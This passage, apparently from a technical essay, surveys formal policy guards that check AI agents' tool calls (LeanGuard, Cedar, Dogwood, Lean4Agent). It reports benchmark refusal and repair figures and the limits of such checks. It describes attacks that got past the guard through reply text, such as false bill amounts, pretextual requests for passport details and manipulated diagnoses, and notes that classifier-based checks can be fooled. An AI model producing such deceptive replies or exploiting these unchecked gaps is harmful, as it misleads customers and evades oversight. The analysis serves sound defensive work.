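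On τ²-bench, the policy refused 1,613 calls, 252 of them because of an argument's value. Most of the others needed something an edit couldn't provide, such as a login or the customer's approval. The tactic found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method (64) or paid for a flight change by card instead of a travel certificate (18). Another 47 of the 252 had no candidate edits.

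The search ran on recorded journals after the tests, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs are often what the task needs. However, an agent that finds the right correction unaided may also be doing the rest of the task well.

### What other systems prove

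Amazon's policy language Cedar has proofs about its design and tests for its code. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of the language and proofs that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that a request fails unless a rule permits it, that the order of the rules doesn't matter and that evaluation always ends. The program that customers use is written in Rust, partly because few developers know Lean and Lean lacks many useful libraries. No proof covers the Rust code. Instead, the developers run both versions on millions of random inputs and compare the answers. These and related tests found 21 bugs, and the work on the proofs found 4 more.

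Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, so a forbid rule with a misspelt attribute, such as "pwner" for "owner", would forbid nothing. LeanGuard would refuse the call. Cedar has a separate validator that catches such mistakes in advance, and Disselkoen and colleagues proved a model of the validator sound. The protection holds only if someone runs the validator and requests have the declared form.

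Cedar's language is also deliberately small, which makes some questions about whole policies decidable. For example, after an author simplifies a set of rules, a solver can check whether the old and new sets allow exactly the same requests. No algorithm can do this for every pair of LeanGuard policies, because their conditions can contain arbitrary Lean functions.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar rules. Standard Cedar evaluates only the current request, so its rules can't require events to happen in a particular order. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a newer language called Dogwood adds conditions on the history of a session. One rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. The 2024 proofs about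 Cedar don't cover conditions on session history.

Plans for Dogwood include rules about what must eventually happen (InfoQ, 2026). A wrapper that can only refuse calls can't enforce these rules by itself. For example, it can't make the agent pay a refund, although it can block a second one.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which would require a proof at every call a financial agent makes. A model translates a firm's written rules into Lean in advance. Each proposed trade then becomes a small theorem, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean proves that it satisfies the rules. The paper presents a design and a plan for introducing it, but no evaluation. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from tests of Cedar's Lean model, which run a finished function on an input. The protocol would have to construct and check a new proof for each trade, so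 the figure doesn't show how fast it would be.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the steps of an agent's plan fit together. Each step has a condition that must hold before it and one that should hold after it, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever a later step needs. This can reveal, for instance, that a step reads a data field that no earlier step produces. The proof assumes that the language model can carry out each step as described. This assumption plays the same role as the contract for the car's network, but no network verifier establishes it here, and Lean4Agent can only check individual runs afterwards. Plans that passed the check did about 12 per cent better on average than plans that failed it. The check helps find mistakes in a plan, but it doesn't stop a forbidden action.

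### Obligations without a formal statement

LeanGuard's theorem takes the rules, the journal and the facts from the database as given. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people then corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, and no proof shows that the Lean rules match the text.

To look for gaps, Sankar and colleagues used a language model to judge the runs against the written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of the runs without a guard and 6.5 per cent (88 runs) of those with LeanGuard and hints. Some of these 88 flags were mistakes. In 18 cases the judge flagged switching on roaming, although the runtime had evidence that the customer's phone was abroad. Other flags involved requirements that the Lean policy doesn't contain, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early.

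Even a short rule can have two Lean translations. Rashie's example is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." This could limit each trade or the day's total. Two trades of 9 per cent each would pass under the first reading and fail under the second. Lean accepts both versions because both are well-formed. Rashie considers translation the protocol's main weakness. He suggests a fixed table linking financial terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which the firm compares Lean's results with those of human reviewers.

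Consent is harder to formalise than a trading limit. The theorem guarantees that a matching, unused confirmation is on record, but not that the customer agreed. If a customer writes "fine, I suppose" after a long conversation about several items, a person or program has to decide which items the reply covers. In the τ²-bench tests, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced a wrong record, such as an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. A real confirmation button would remove this source of error, but customers can still press it without reading what they are approving.

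With a formal model of the database, somebody could prove that the adapter copies an order's owner and status correctly. The proof wouldn't show that the database entries are true, for example that a parcel marked "delivered" has arrived.

LeanGuard does not check the reply to the customer. On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, but it did not allow a call that changed data in any of them. The harm was in the text of the replies, such as a false bill amount, a request for passport details under a pretext or a manipulated diagnosis. In customer service and travel, attacks judged only on the reply succeeded in 41.0 per cent of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it.

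The obstacle in these cases is that we have no formula that is true exactly when a customer has understood and agreed, or when a diagnosis is misleading. Without one, there is no precise question for an algorithm to answer, so a faster solver or a simpler policy language wouldn't help. The problem isn't undecidability, as in Rice's theorem, because the journal is finite and the evaluator always stops.

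Some systems use another language model to check some policy conditions. A policy in *Sapien* (2026) can include conditions in plain English, which a model classifies at run time, and Lean4Agent uses a model as a judge in a similar way. This lets a policy cover more, but the classifier can be wrong and an attacker may be able to fool it. A policy author can limit the harm by using the classifier's answer only as a requirement on top of the formal rules. A wrong "yes" then can't allow a call that a formal rule rejects, although a wrong "no" can still block a legitimate call.
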